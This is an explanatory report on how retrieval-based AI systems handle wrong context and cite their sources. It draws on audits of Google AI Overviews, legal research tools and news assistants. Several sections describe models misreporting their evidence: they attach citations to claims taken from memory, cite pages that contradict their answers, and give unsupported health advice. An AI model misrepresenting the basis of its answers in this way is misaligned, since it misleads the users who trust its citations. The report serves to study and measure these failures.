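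With the correct value of *p*, the method scored about 30, 37 and 51 on GRACE for Qwen when 25%, 50% and 75% of the contexts were right, beating the best other method at each share by 26, 21 and 11 points. When 90% or more were right, its lead was too small to distinguish from chance, so for a well-maintained collection, simply following the context may do just as well with less work.

Most of the gain came from the notes. When Qwen had a wrong context for a question it could answer unaided, it gave the right answer only 8.2% of the time with the ordinary prompt, but 67.0% of the time with the notes. Chen and colleagues' prompt, which asks for the model's own answer before the final one, uses the same idea.

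GRACE may exaggerate the harm a wrong context does in ordinary text, because its contexts are lists of facts. In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026), the accuracy of the small model Qwen3-8B fell from 76.3% to 7.6% when the conflicting evidence was knowledge-graph facts, but only to 52.4% when it was text. Some of GRACE's false facts are also absurd. Its software used George Washington as the false answer in 101 of the 675 wrong contexts, including one that listed him as a child of the musician Fela Kuti. Excluding the Washington cases barely changed the method's overall score.

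The method did less well on material it hadn't trained on. Pham and Tran fixed their predictions in advance and ran it on *ClashEval*, with 89% of the documents altered. With Llama it scored −29.1, while GenRead, which ignores the retrieved text and answers from memory, scored −9.5. The selector was overconfident there: it gave answers an average probability of 49%, but they were right 18% of the time. On yes-or-no questions about housing law, which Qwen got wrong 60% of the time from memory, the method scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for the ordinary prompt.

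An earlier version also failed on general trivia, scoring 21.8 with Qwen against 45.4 for GenRead. Its selector had learned to treat names in the notes as possible answers, and it answered a question about an author who had piloted steamboats with "Mississippi River". Pham and Tran fixed this, but they acknowledge that a new type of question may require retraining the selector. A team would therefore need labelled examples from its own product as well as an estimate of *p*.

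### Training the model to arbitrate

Another approach trains the model to choose between sources, which avoids extra steps when a user asks a question. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose one such method, TRACE, in *Parameters vs. Context*. During training, the model proposes answers, a stronger model criticises them, and a judge decides when to stop. The researchers keep the right and wrong answers from this process, including cases where the model abandoned a right answer. They label each example according to whether the model's memory, the context or both support the right answer. They then train the model further to make the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less so.

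The finished model answers without a debate, so it takes no more computation to run than before. Huang and colleagues report that it resists misleading text better and still uses correct text. They also found that such training sometimes made models stop partway through the right answer, as in "Fort Dear", so they added a penalty for stopping early.

TRACE excludes every question for which neither source is right, so the model learns which source to choose but not when to reject both. Under Pham and Tran's scoring, however, abstaining is the best choice if no answer has more than an even chance of being right. The mix of examples also teaches the model how often to expect contexts to be right, and a developer can't easily change that expectation afterwards.

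Another trained method, TCR, shows how poorly such gains may transfer. It adds components that give the model three measurements: how closely the text matches the question, whether the two are factually consistent, and whether the model can answer unaided. *Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that TCR cut the rate at which misleading text overrode the model's knowledge by 29.3 percentage points compared with prompting. But when Pham and Tran retrained it from the published code and ran it on GRACE, it scored 17.0 overall, below the ordinary prompt's 27.5, and −41.5 with wrong contexts. They had to repair three faults in the code and build some of the training data themselves, so their copy may be weaker than the original. Even so, the result gives teams a reason to test a trained arbiter on their own documents before relying on the published gains.

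### Showing both answers

A system can also leave the choice to the user. Pham and Tran's method can reply in the form "According to the provided information, X. As far as I know, Y." On GRACE with wrong contexts, Qwen gave a wrong answer with no warning 69.2% of the time under the ordinary prompt. Flagging conflicts in the reply reduced this to 11.1%. The right answer appeared somewhere in 63.6% of the two-part replies, compared with 3.4% of the ordinary ones.

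The system flagged a conflict in 76.9% of cases where the context was wrong, but it also raised false alarms in 12.7% of cases where the context was right. If 95% of contexts in a collection were right, those rates would produce about 121 false warnings and 38 correct ones for every 1,000 questions. Users might start to ignore the warnings if they found that three out of four were false.

The wording of the second part can help. When Qwen wrote that it was confident, its own answer was right 79.9% of the time, compared with 28.3% when it wrote that it was not sure. But two-thirds of its replies contained no such wording. Pham and Tran did not test whether people notice the warning or choose the right answer after reading it.

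Giving two answers makes sense when a medical question is contested or two people share a name. If a user asks for the current number of countries, the system should give only the newest figure, with its date. For a private fact such as ACME's revenue, it should give only the figure from the filing, because a second answer would be a guess.

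## When the answer misstates the page it cites

A system can find the right page, choose it over the alternatives and still misreport it. On the ACME question, it might cite the correct filing but write that revenue grew by 3% over the previous year, when the 3% in the filing is growth over the previous quarter. The number and the citation are both right, so a reader has to open the filing to notice the error.

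Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, compared Google's generated answers with the pages those answers cited. Three of the examples below come from their results, and the one about a law comes from the instructions they gave their software. The Berlin example is adapted from *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024).

| Error | Source | Answer |
|---|---|---|
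| Added detail | Pages name the festival's own site, StubHub and others as sellers of Coachella tickets | Tickets are available on AXS |
| Dropped qualification | According to John Smith, the new law starts in July 2026 | The new law starts in July 2026 |
| Merged sources | One page dates the 2026 Oscars, and another gives 10:30 p.m. as the end of the 2025 ceremony | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m. |
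| Reversed meaning | Artemis II will loop around the Moon without going into lunar orbit | Artemis II orbits the Moon |
| Real page cited for something it doesn't contain | A document mentions Berlin but not that it is the capital | Berlin is the capital of Germany |

Some of these errors are easier to detect than others. A text search for "AXS" would show that the cited pages never mention it. A text search would miss the errors about the law and the Oscars, because every word of the answer about the law appears in its source and each half of the Oscars answer matches one of the pages. The Berlin answer is true, so a test that checks only accuracy would pass it.

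### Citations for answers from memory

A model generates text in order, and the citation usually comes after the claim. A model that already has the answer in parametric memory can write it first and then attach whichever passage looks close enough. Researchers call this post-rationalisation. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* therefore distinguishes a document that supports a claim from one that the model used to produce it.

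In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured how often claims come from memory in this way. They used Longpre and colleagues' method of altering a value in the retrieved passages. Six open models, with up to about 15 billion parameters, still gave the original value for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims the method could classify. The four largest models attached a citation to between 89% and 100% of these claims from memory, about the same share as for claims taken from the passages.

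How often a model answers from memory depends on how the test alters the passages. Qwen2.5-14B did so 8.5% of the time when the altered date was two to five years off, and 17.6% when it was more than a century off. An earlier version of the test left the passages' titles unchanged, which roughly doubled the measured rates. In about a quarter of cases, Qwen2.5-14B reported the altered value, but also gave the one from memory and flagged the source as apparently wrong.

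Training a search agent to find correct answers doesn't seem to solve the problem. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, compared a model with three search agents trained from it with rewards for correct answers. On questions based on Wikipedia, roughly one citation in seven pointed to a source the model hadn't used. Two of the agents did no better than the original model, and one did slightly worse.

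When the cited page supports the claim, a reader can confirm the claim there, however the model arrived at it. The harm comes when the page and the model's memory differ. For example, an editor may correct a figure, and the system may then give the old figure with a link to the corrected page. Abbas and colleagues' experiment reproduces this situation with altered passages.

### How to measure support

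To measure how well citations support an answer, software first splits the answer into single claims and replaces words such as "it" with the names they refer to, so that each claim makes sense on its own. It then compares each claim with the cited text and labels the claim supported or unsupported.

Both steps can go wrong. Xu and colleagues' software split an AI Overview about the 2026 NFL draft into 13 claims but missed one fact, that ESPN would broadcast the draft. When people checked 100 overviews, they found that only 24 of the 1,379 extracted claims were faulty, but the software had missed 273 facts, so about one fact in six never reached the second step.

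For that step, people agreed with the software on 98 of 100 labels, and in both disagreements the software had been too lenient. This is a good result, but the sample was small, with only 20 examples of each label, so even a label with no errors could have a true error rate of about 14%.

Simpler checkers can miss plain contradictions. Abbas and colleagues used a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, and its scores were no better than chance at telling whether a claim came from memory or from the passages. They attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with what they have written. That would explain why the check can't reveal an answer from memory when the cited page agrees with it, but in this experiment no cited passage could agree, because the alterations had removed the remembered value from every passage. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage lacked the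 claimed value for all 35 claims from memory and contained it for 96.5% of the other cited claims, so a plain text search would have separated the two groups almost perfectly.

Judges also have to decide how much inference to allow. Xu and colleagues counted the Oscars claim as loosely supported, partly because another page gave the ceremony's usual length as three and a half hours. A stricter judge might reject the claim because it took the time from the previous year's event.

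### Unsupported claims in Google's AI Overviews

Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, Xu and colleagues sent Google 55,393 trending queries from the United States. Google returned an AI Overview for 7,583 of them, or 13.7%. It did so much more often for queries phrased as questions (64.7%) than for others (9.5%). The researchers collected the text of the cited pages and had Grok 4.1 Fast check 98,020 claims against it:

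| Label | Relation to the cited pages | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Direct support | 84.6% |
| Vague | Support in broader or less specific terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | Pages that contradict one another | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | Contradiction by a cited page | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No mention in the retrieved text | 7.0% |

The last three rows make up the 11.0% of claims that the study counts as unsupported. Claims that conflict with at least one cited page account for 4.1 percentage points, and claims that the retrieved text doesn't address account for 7.0 (the parts don't add up to 11.0 because of rounding). Some ambiguous claims aren't the model's error. For example, two cited pages gave different years for Dan Levy's film *Good Grief*, so no answer could have agreed with both.

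Some of the claims in the 11.0% probably did have support. The researchers didn't collect text from YouTube, Facebook and other social platforms, which supplied about 14% of the citations. If those pages supported every incorrect or omitted claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. That assumption is too generous, because a claim that contradicts one cited page still does so even if a video supports it. Counting only those overviews' omitted claims as supported gives about 6.7%. Live data also caused some claims to be wrongly counted as unsupported. Weather overviews gave current temperatures, but the cited pages had often changed by the time the software read them.

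The true figure could also be higher, because some labels were too lenient. In the validation sample, one of the 20 clear labels and one of the 20 vague ones were too generous. If 5% of all claims labeled clear or vague were in fact unsupported, the total would be about 15.5%, though some of the clear ones may only have needed relabeling as vague. The 11.0% is therefore a reasonable central estimate, with wide uncertainty in both directions.

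It also describes a particular mix of queries, about half of them on sports. After the researchers removed queries about live data, support was between 85.9% and 94.8% in all of the 19 topics except climate, where weather queries dominate. Health had the highest rate, but with only 74 overviews.

A source's credibility was largely unrelated to whether it supported the claim. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sites cited in AI Overviews had an average credibility of 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all first-page search results. The top three results scored higher than the cited sites. A model can misstate a careful news report as easily as a blog post. Rating sources, as the reranking method of Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon does, can make the retrieved pages more likely to be true, but these results suggest that it won't make the answer match them.

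### From single claims to whole answers

If each claim had an independent 11% chance of being unsupported, the chance that an answer with ten claims contained at least one unsupported claim would be

$$1-0.89^{10}\approx69\%$$

The overviews averaged about 13 claims, so by the same calculation 78% of them would contain at least one unsupported claim. But Xu and colleagues found that 41.9% were fully supported, so only about 58% contained one.

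The main reason is probably that unsupported claims cluster in the same answers. Suppose 100 answers contain ten claims each, and 110 of the 1,000 claims are unsupported. Those 110 could be spread across all 100 answers, or they could fill 11 answers and leave the other 89 with none. Clustering is likely because one mistake can affect several claims, such as when a model confuses two events or a weather page has changed. In the study, 205 overviews had support for fewer than half of their claims, including 64 that had support for none.

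Differences in length also explain some of the gap, since a short overview has fewer chances to contain an error. The 41.9% figure is somewhat too high because the software never checked the facts it failed to extract.

Because unsupported claims cluster, a fully supported answer is more likely than one would expect from the 69%, but the flawed answers contain more unsupported claims. The overviews with at least one had about 2.5 on average, so a reader who finds one has reason to be more suspicious of the rest of that answer.

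### Right answers with the wrong evidence in CiteVQA

AI Overviews cite whole web pages. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task by requiring a model to mark the exact paragraph, table or figure that supports its answer. Its 1,897 questions cover 711 PDFs that average about 41 pages. The model receives the pages as images, so the test measures reading and citing without depending on a retriever.

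To find out which evidence each question needed, the researchers hid one element at a time and asked a strong model to answer. If the model failed, they marked the hidden element as crucial. They also removed questions that another model could answer without any document.

A response passes only if its answer scores at least 4 out of 5 and its citation is also good enough. The citation passes if a judge gives its relevance at least 4 out of 5, or if the marked boxes match at least 60% of the crucial elements. The table gives three models' average answer scores, scaled to 100, and the percentage of responses that passed both parts:

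| | Answer score | Right answer and citation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5 |

GPT-5.4 had the highest average answer score of the 20 models tested, 87.1, but it passed 59.0% of the time when the citation also had to be right. Subtracting one figure from the other doesn't give the share of correct answers with bad citations, because the answer score includes partial credit. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers scored slightly lower, but its pass rate was 17 points higher, so a buyer who compared only answer scores would choose GPT-5.4 despite its weaker citations.

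Ma and colleagues attribute 35% to 52% of the failures to a wrong page or wrong element, and only 1% to 5% to imprecise box boundaries. Most of the rest were wrong answers. According to The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers*, the Gemini 3 models found the correct page in over 87% of cases and Qwen3-VL-235B in just under 58%. In one example, Qwen3-VL-235B answered correctly but marked areas that were blank or contained only part of the evidence.

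Some of the failures still come from how models have to report their evidence. In *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026) had six open models quote their evidence word for word and used separate software to find each quotation on the page. Among correct answers, the share without adequate evidence fell from 82–97% to 39–65%. A model that is bad at writing coordinates may put its box on a different element, which would count as citing the wrong evidence in Ma and colleagues' breakdown.

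The follow-up tested only open models, so this result doesn't show how much of GPT-5.4's drop has the same cause. Even with quotations, at least 39% of the open models' correct answers lacked adequate evidence. Further training on quoting reduced that share to 28.4% for one small model.

### FACTS Grounding and its judges

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of long answers based on a supplied document. Each prompt tells the model to use only that document, which may be up to 32,000 tokens long. In the original version, three language models judged each response, which failed if it contained even one unsupported claim or didn't properly address the request.

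Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, published results in December 2025 from a second version, which has two new judges. The table shows seven of the 15 models, with their scores on a separate set of questions that require web search:

| | Faithful to the document | Correct with web search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 60.0% |
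| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 77.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 83.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 62.4% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 74.8% |

Newer models have replaced all of these, so the table is not a ranking of current products. It shows that a model can get better at finding answers without becoming more faithful to a document. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 20 points higher on web search than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but five points lower on faithfulness.

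The absolute scores need more caution. Cheng and colleagues compared several possible judges with human ratings of 320 responses. Their published figures imply that people found 68 of the responses unfaithful and 252 faithful, and that the judges divided them as follows:

| Judge | Unfaithful responses caught | Faithful responses failed | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (first version) | 10 of 68 | 3 of 252 | 80.9% |
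| Gemini 2.5 Flash (second version) | 33 of 68 | 42 of 252 | 75.9% |
| GPT-5 (second version) | 46 of 68 | 69 of 252 | 71.6% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people most often but missed 58 of the 68 unfaithful responses. Because most responses were faithful, a judge could pass nearly all of them and still usually agree with people. Evaluating an automatic judge therefore requires measuring the share of bad answers it catches, as well as how often it agrees with people.

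The final score averages the scores from the two newer judges. At their error rates, a model whose responses were all faithful would score about 78%, and one whose responses were all unfaithful would still score about 42%. Those error rates can't hold for every model, because o3 scored below 42%, although some of its responses may have failed for not addressing the request. The scores are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how many of their answers contain an unsupported claim.

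Changing the judges may also have lowered the scores. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.8% from the time of the first version. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2% on the second version, which uses the same prompts, though the later model may also have differed from the preview.

### Checking claims after generation

A product can run the same kind of check before it shows an answer. Of the 320 responses, 21% were unfaithful. If a system had used GPT-5 as the judge and shown only the 205 responses it passed, 11% of those would have been unfaithful. The system would also have withheld 115 responses, 69 of them faithful.

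Whether halving the rate is worth that loss depends on what happens to the rejected answers. Checking individual claims loses less, because the system can remove one sentence and keep the rest. Xu and colleagues' method needs two more model calls per answer, one to extract the claims and one to compare them with the full text of every cited page.

Removing unsupported claims can also leave an answer too vague to be useful. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and is told only that the company "faced challenges". The document supports that statement, but the statement doesn't answer the question. FACTS Grounding therefore checks separately whether a response addresses the request.

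Another option is to keep the claim and look for a better citation. This helps if the model used the right page and cited the wrong one. But if the claim came from the model's memory, the search finds a page that supports it, and the user still can't tell that the model didn't rely on the documents.

Abbas and colleagues compared ten ways of detecting claims that a model makes from memory rather than from the retrieved passages. The best method compares the probability of the disputed word with and without the passages. Given one claim from memory and one from the passages, it correctly identifies which is which about 79% of the time. They concluded that this is too inaccurate to act on, because claims from memory are uncommon, so many of the warnings would be false.

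A check against the cited page can't detect errors in the page itself. The statement that Thierry Henry manages Monaco would pass if the cited copy of Wikipedia dated from when he did. The check also can't detect omissions. Suppose a page gives the usual dose of a drug and a lower dose for people with kidney disease, and the answer gives only the usual dose. The page supports the answer, but the missing exception could harm a patient. To catch the omission, a checker needs a list of what the answer should include, like those Kim and colleagues prepared for each medical question. Most products have no such list for the questions their users ask.

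Requiring the model to quote the exact sentence it relies on makes part of the check more dependable. Ordinary software can confirm that the sentence is on the page, and a user can read it without opening the whole document. Software can also check that every number in the answer appears in the quotation. Neither check would catch the ACME error, because "3%" appears in the filing, so someone still has to compare "the previous year" with "the previous quarter".

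A team can measure what its checker misses by planting errors in answers that people have already verified. It might add an invented detail, remove a qualification, combine two years' figures, reverse a statement or move a citation to another page. The team should count results separately for each kind of error, because a checker that catches every invented detail may still miss most of the dropped qualifications. Running the original answers through the same checker shows how often it rejects a claim that the page supports.

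## Checking reliability claims against deployed products

Buyers and users of a finished retrieval system usually can't look inside it, so they have to compare the seller's claims with whatever outside auditors have found.

### What sellers promise

In its May 2024 blog post explaining the glue-on-pizza answer, Google wrote that AI Overviews "generally don't 'hallucinate' or make things up" as other language model products might, because overviews show only information that top web results back up. It attributed most errors to other causes, such as misinterpreting a query.

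*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) collected reliability claims made by legal research companies. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext wrote that its assistant, CoCounsel, "does not make up facts". An executive of Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, said retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero" in Westlaw's research tool. None of the companies had published clear evidence for these claims.

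Whether a reliability claim holds up depends largely on what the company means by a hallucination. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to use the word only for invented cases and statutes, while another used it for any plausible but completely false response. LexisNexis promises only that its links lead to real legal documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could meet that standard by citing *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school desegregation ruling, in reply to every question. When they asked LexisNexis's assistant, Lexis+ AI, for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, it named a real case decided by another judge.

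### Legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the test, to avoid suspicion that they had kept only the questions the products failed. Eighty were general research questions, 70 were about law that varies between courts or had changed, 30 were about simple facts, and 22 contained a false premise. Between March and May 2024, they pasted each question into Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products and graded every response by hand.

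A response counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claim, and as incomplete if it refused to answer or gave no citation for its key claims. Another grader, working only from the written criteria, matched the original labels on 85.4% of a sample of 48 responses.

| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
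| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% |

Ask Practical Law AI appears as safe as Lexis+ AI in the last column mainly because it seldom gave a complete answer. Excluding incomplete responses, it hallucinated nearly half the time, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI. Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, not case law. Westlaw's high hallucination rate partly reflects its longer answers, which averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

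All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without any documents, so the study supports the claim that grounding lowers the average error rate. The comparison may overstate the products' advantage, though, because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which could have caused extra errors.

Many of the errors would pass a check that only confirms that a citation links to a real source. Westlaw's tool reported the opposite of what the Supreme Court held in *Robers v. United States*. Lexis+ AI described the rule from *Arturo D.* as current law and cited the decision that overturned it. Westlaw's tool also stated rules from overruled cases without citing anything. Magesh and colleagues suspect that it adds citations after writing the text and leaves out cases that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. If so, the safeguard removes the citation but leaves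 the claim, so a lawyer has no source to check for the statements most likely to be false.

After the test, LexisNexis released a second version and wrote that its "promise is not perfection", but only that the linked citations are free of hallucinations. This promise is defensible but much narrower than what a lawyer might take from the original slogan. Thomson Reuters refused the researchers access three times and granted it only after they had published their first results. When they tested its Westlaw tool, it had the highest hallucination rate of the three.

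These rates describe products from the spring of 2024, on questions chosen partly to expose weaknesses, so they should not be applied to what the companies sell now. Newer models alone don't eliminate the problem. In HalluHard, about a third of the claims that two leading models made about legal cases failed the check even with web search. However, those models searched the open web rather than a legal database.

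### News assistants

In *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, March 2025), the Tow Center for Digital Journalism reported an early test of how eight AI search tools cite news. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

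When asked to identify the article an excerpt came from, the tools generally guessed if they couldn't find it, and some invented links or cited copies on other sites. Paid versions gave more answers that were confident but wrong than free versions did. A licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company did not guarantee accurate citation. Few people use a chatbot to identify an excerpt, so the test reveals little about everyday error rates, but its correct answers were indisputable.

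The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC followed with a much larger study of ordinary news questions, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 responses from the free versions of four assistants. In May and June 2025, the broadcasters asked the assistants 30 shared questions, such as "Is Trump starting a trade war?", and told them to use the broadcasters' reporting where possible.

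| | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

The 45% includes answers with missing sources, opinion presented as fact or insufficient context, as well as inaccurate answers. The share with a significant accuracy problem was 20%. Gemini also raises the average, but the other three assistants still have a high average of about 34%.

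When asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a satirical radio segment as fact. It credited Radio France, but its link led to a video from *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information.

The BBC had run an earlier round alone, and between the two rounds the share of responses to its questions that had a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. Refusals also fell, from 3% in the earlier round to 0.5% (17 of 3,113 questions) across all the broadcasters in the later one. An assistant that almost never declines will answer some questions without good evidence.

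The graders knew their subjects well, but they were judging how other companies' products treated their own employers' work. The EBU used the results to argue for more control over that work and for regulatory attention. Another panel might draw the line between minor and significant problems differently. An outsider can confirm a sourcing problem, such as the *Telegraph* link, more easily than a judgment about context.

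### The Oumi test of AI Overviews

The New York Times asked Oumi, a startup whose products include software for detecting hallucinations, to test Google's AI Overviews on SimpleQA's factual questions. Oumi examined 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. According to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the Times article, accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%.

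Oumi's own account, *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), shows that the second comparison uses only 158 questions, those for which Oumi could reliably collect the overview and its citations both times. The 37% and 56% it reports are shares of all the overviews, and they come to about 42% and 60% of the correct answers.

The rise is still unlikely to be chance. The number of correct overviews with an unsupported claim went from about 58 to 88, and even if as many answers as possible had changed in both directions, McNemar's test would give

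$$\chi^2=\frac{(88-58)^2}{88+58}\approx6.2$$

which exceeds the usual threshold of 3.84. But questions whose citations are easy to collect may not resemble the others.

In a larger sample of 1,609 overviews from Gemini 3, the later version, about 91% answered the question correctly, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. Oumi graded accuracy only on the fact that the question asked for, so an additional detail could be true and still count against the overview. Oumi also compared the text only with the passages that Google's links pointed to, so it would have marked a claim as unsupported if the evidence was elsewhere on the page.

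Google's spokesperson told the Times that the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. Errors in the answer key could affect the 91% figure, but they can't explain the low level of support, which was measured by comparing the overviews with their sources. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three points of their scores on the corrected version that Google prefers.

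The complaint about unrepresentative questions is stronger. On trending searches, Xu and colleagues found 11% of claims unsupported, compared with 33% in Oumi's test. The results for whole answers are close, with 42% of overviews fully supported in one study and 39% both correct and fully supported in the other. Xu and colleagues' overviews contained about 13 claims each, while Oumi's contained about three, so most answers still had at least one unsupported claim despite the lower rate per claim.

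The Times article also multiplied Oumi's error rate by Google's five trillion searches a year to estimate tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. This assumes that every search produces an overview. If 13.7% do, as in Xu and colleagues' sample, the same calculation gives about 7 million an hour. Both estimates also assume that ordinary searches are as hard as SimpleQA questions.

Google's own tests suggest that retrieval greatly improves accuracy. Google reported that Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time, and says that AI Overviews, which search before answering, are more accurate. If the tests are comparable, search removed about two-thirds of the errors.

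The remaining errors don't fit Google's 2024 account very well. In response to a question about when Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the overview linked to the organisation's list of members, which included him, but incorrectly reported no record of his induction. The search had found the right page, but the model's answer contradicted it.

### Health questions

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) tested Google's AI Overviews on health questions, where errors can do more harm. In September 2026 they sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations. For each question, physicians have listed what a good answer should include and avoid. Google returned an overview for 96.4% of the questions.

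The researchers used HallOumi, a public checker from Oumi, to compare each statement with the pages cited for it. It found support for 47.1% of the 12,175 statements it could score. People then labelled 100 statements, and the checker turned out to be too strict. It had accepted 76.1% of the statements that people considered supported and rejected 90.9% of those that they considered unsupported. Correcting for both rates gives

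$$\frac{0.471+0.909-1}{0.761+0.909-1}\approx56.7\%$$

With so few labels, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 45.3% to 68.6%. Another 20.8% of all statements in the overviews were factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

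Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against the physicians' lists. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Most of the lost accuracy points were for missing content, partly because overviews are short. More worryingly, for the 2,065 questions where physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the overviews made at least one such claim. The overviews did much better on emergencies, where 94.9% of the relevant ones urged care with appropriate speed.

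An overview's share of supported statements had almost no correlation (0.01) with its combined score for accuracy and completeness, and overviews that cited nothing scored about as well as the rest (40.4% and 39.2%). The researchers suggest that Gemini may answer mostly from parametric memory and find citations afterwards, or that the pages themselves may be outdated, but they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

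Measurement error could also hide a modest relationship. The checker scored only about four statements per overview, and its verdicts differed from people's on 19 of the 100 labelled statements, so each overview's support score is rough. The correlation among short questions was statistically significant, but at 0.06 it is too weak to help anyone choose which overview to trust.

### Why the audits of AI Overviews disagree

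An estimated 43% of the cited statements in Agnoli and colleagues' study lacked support, about four times the 11% that Xu and colleagues reported for the same product in the same year. The studies differ in nearly every choice that affects such a figure:

| | Xu and colleagues | Oumi | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Trending searches | SimpleQA | Health conversations |
| Date (2026) | March–April | February | September |
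| Unit checked | Single claim | Sentence or claim | Paragraph or bullet point |
| Text compared | All the cited pages | Linked passages | Pages cited for that statement |
| Checker | Grok 4.1 Fast | HallOumi++ | HallOumi |
| Supported | 89.0% | 67% | 47.1%, corrected to 56.7% |

Agnoli and colleagues think that their harder questions and stricter checker explain much of the gap. The correction already allows for the checker's strictness, as far as 100 labels can measure it. Their questions were longer, with a median of 31 words, and the checker found more support when questions were simple. But the effect was small, with support at 52.2% for the least complex questions and 46.3% for the most complex. The subject doesn't explain the gap either, because health had the highest support of any topic in Xu and colleagues' study, although from only 74 overviews.

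The unit probably matters more. Xu and colleagues split each answer into single facts, while HallOumi needs one stretch of a cited page to support a whole sentence. If a sentence contains three facts, each with an independent 11% chance of lacking support, the chance that the sentence fails is

$$1-0.89^3\approx30\%$$

Agnoli and colleagues counted a paragraph as passing if at least half of its factual sentences passed. This rule softens the effect for long paragraphs but not for one-sentence bullet points.

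The choice of text shifts the results in the same direction. Suppose an overview cites a hospital's page for a dose that appears only on a government page, and cites the government page elsewhere. Xu and colleagues' method would count the dose as supported because it accepts evidence from any cited page, but Agnoli and colleagues' method would not. Their stricter rule suits readers who expect to find the evidence at the link beside a sentence.

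Accounting for how the studies treated unreadable pages narrows the gap a little. Unlike Xu and colleagues, Agnoli and colleagues left out statements whose only evidence might have been on a page they couldn't read. If they had counted all of those statements as unsupported, their uncorrected figure would have been about 39% instead of 47.1%.

Differences in measurement therefore probably explain much of the gap, but finding out exactly how much would require running the same checker on both sets of overviews. Until someone does that, neither number can serve as a general error rate for AI Overviews.

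### Whether users open the sources

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* used browsing data from 900 US adults to measure how often people open the sources of AI summaries. According to figures quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic*, people clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits to pages with an AI summary. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one.

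People report checking far more than that. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a third of those who saw AI search answers said they consistently clicked through to the sources, and 28% said they rarely or never did. If a third of users did so, the click rate should be far above 1%. The kind of question may explain part of the difference, since few people would verify the time of a football match, but people probably also overestimate how often they check.

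Survey figures on how often people click from chatbots to original sources depend on who is counted. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that 4% of all respondents in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey always or often click through. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, gives 42% from the same survey, counting only those who use chatbots for news. The two figures agree, since about 10% of people use chatbots for news. For ChatGPT, Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that one in four users say they click through.

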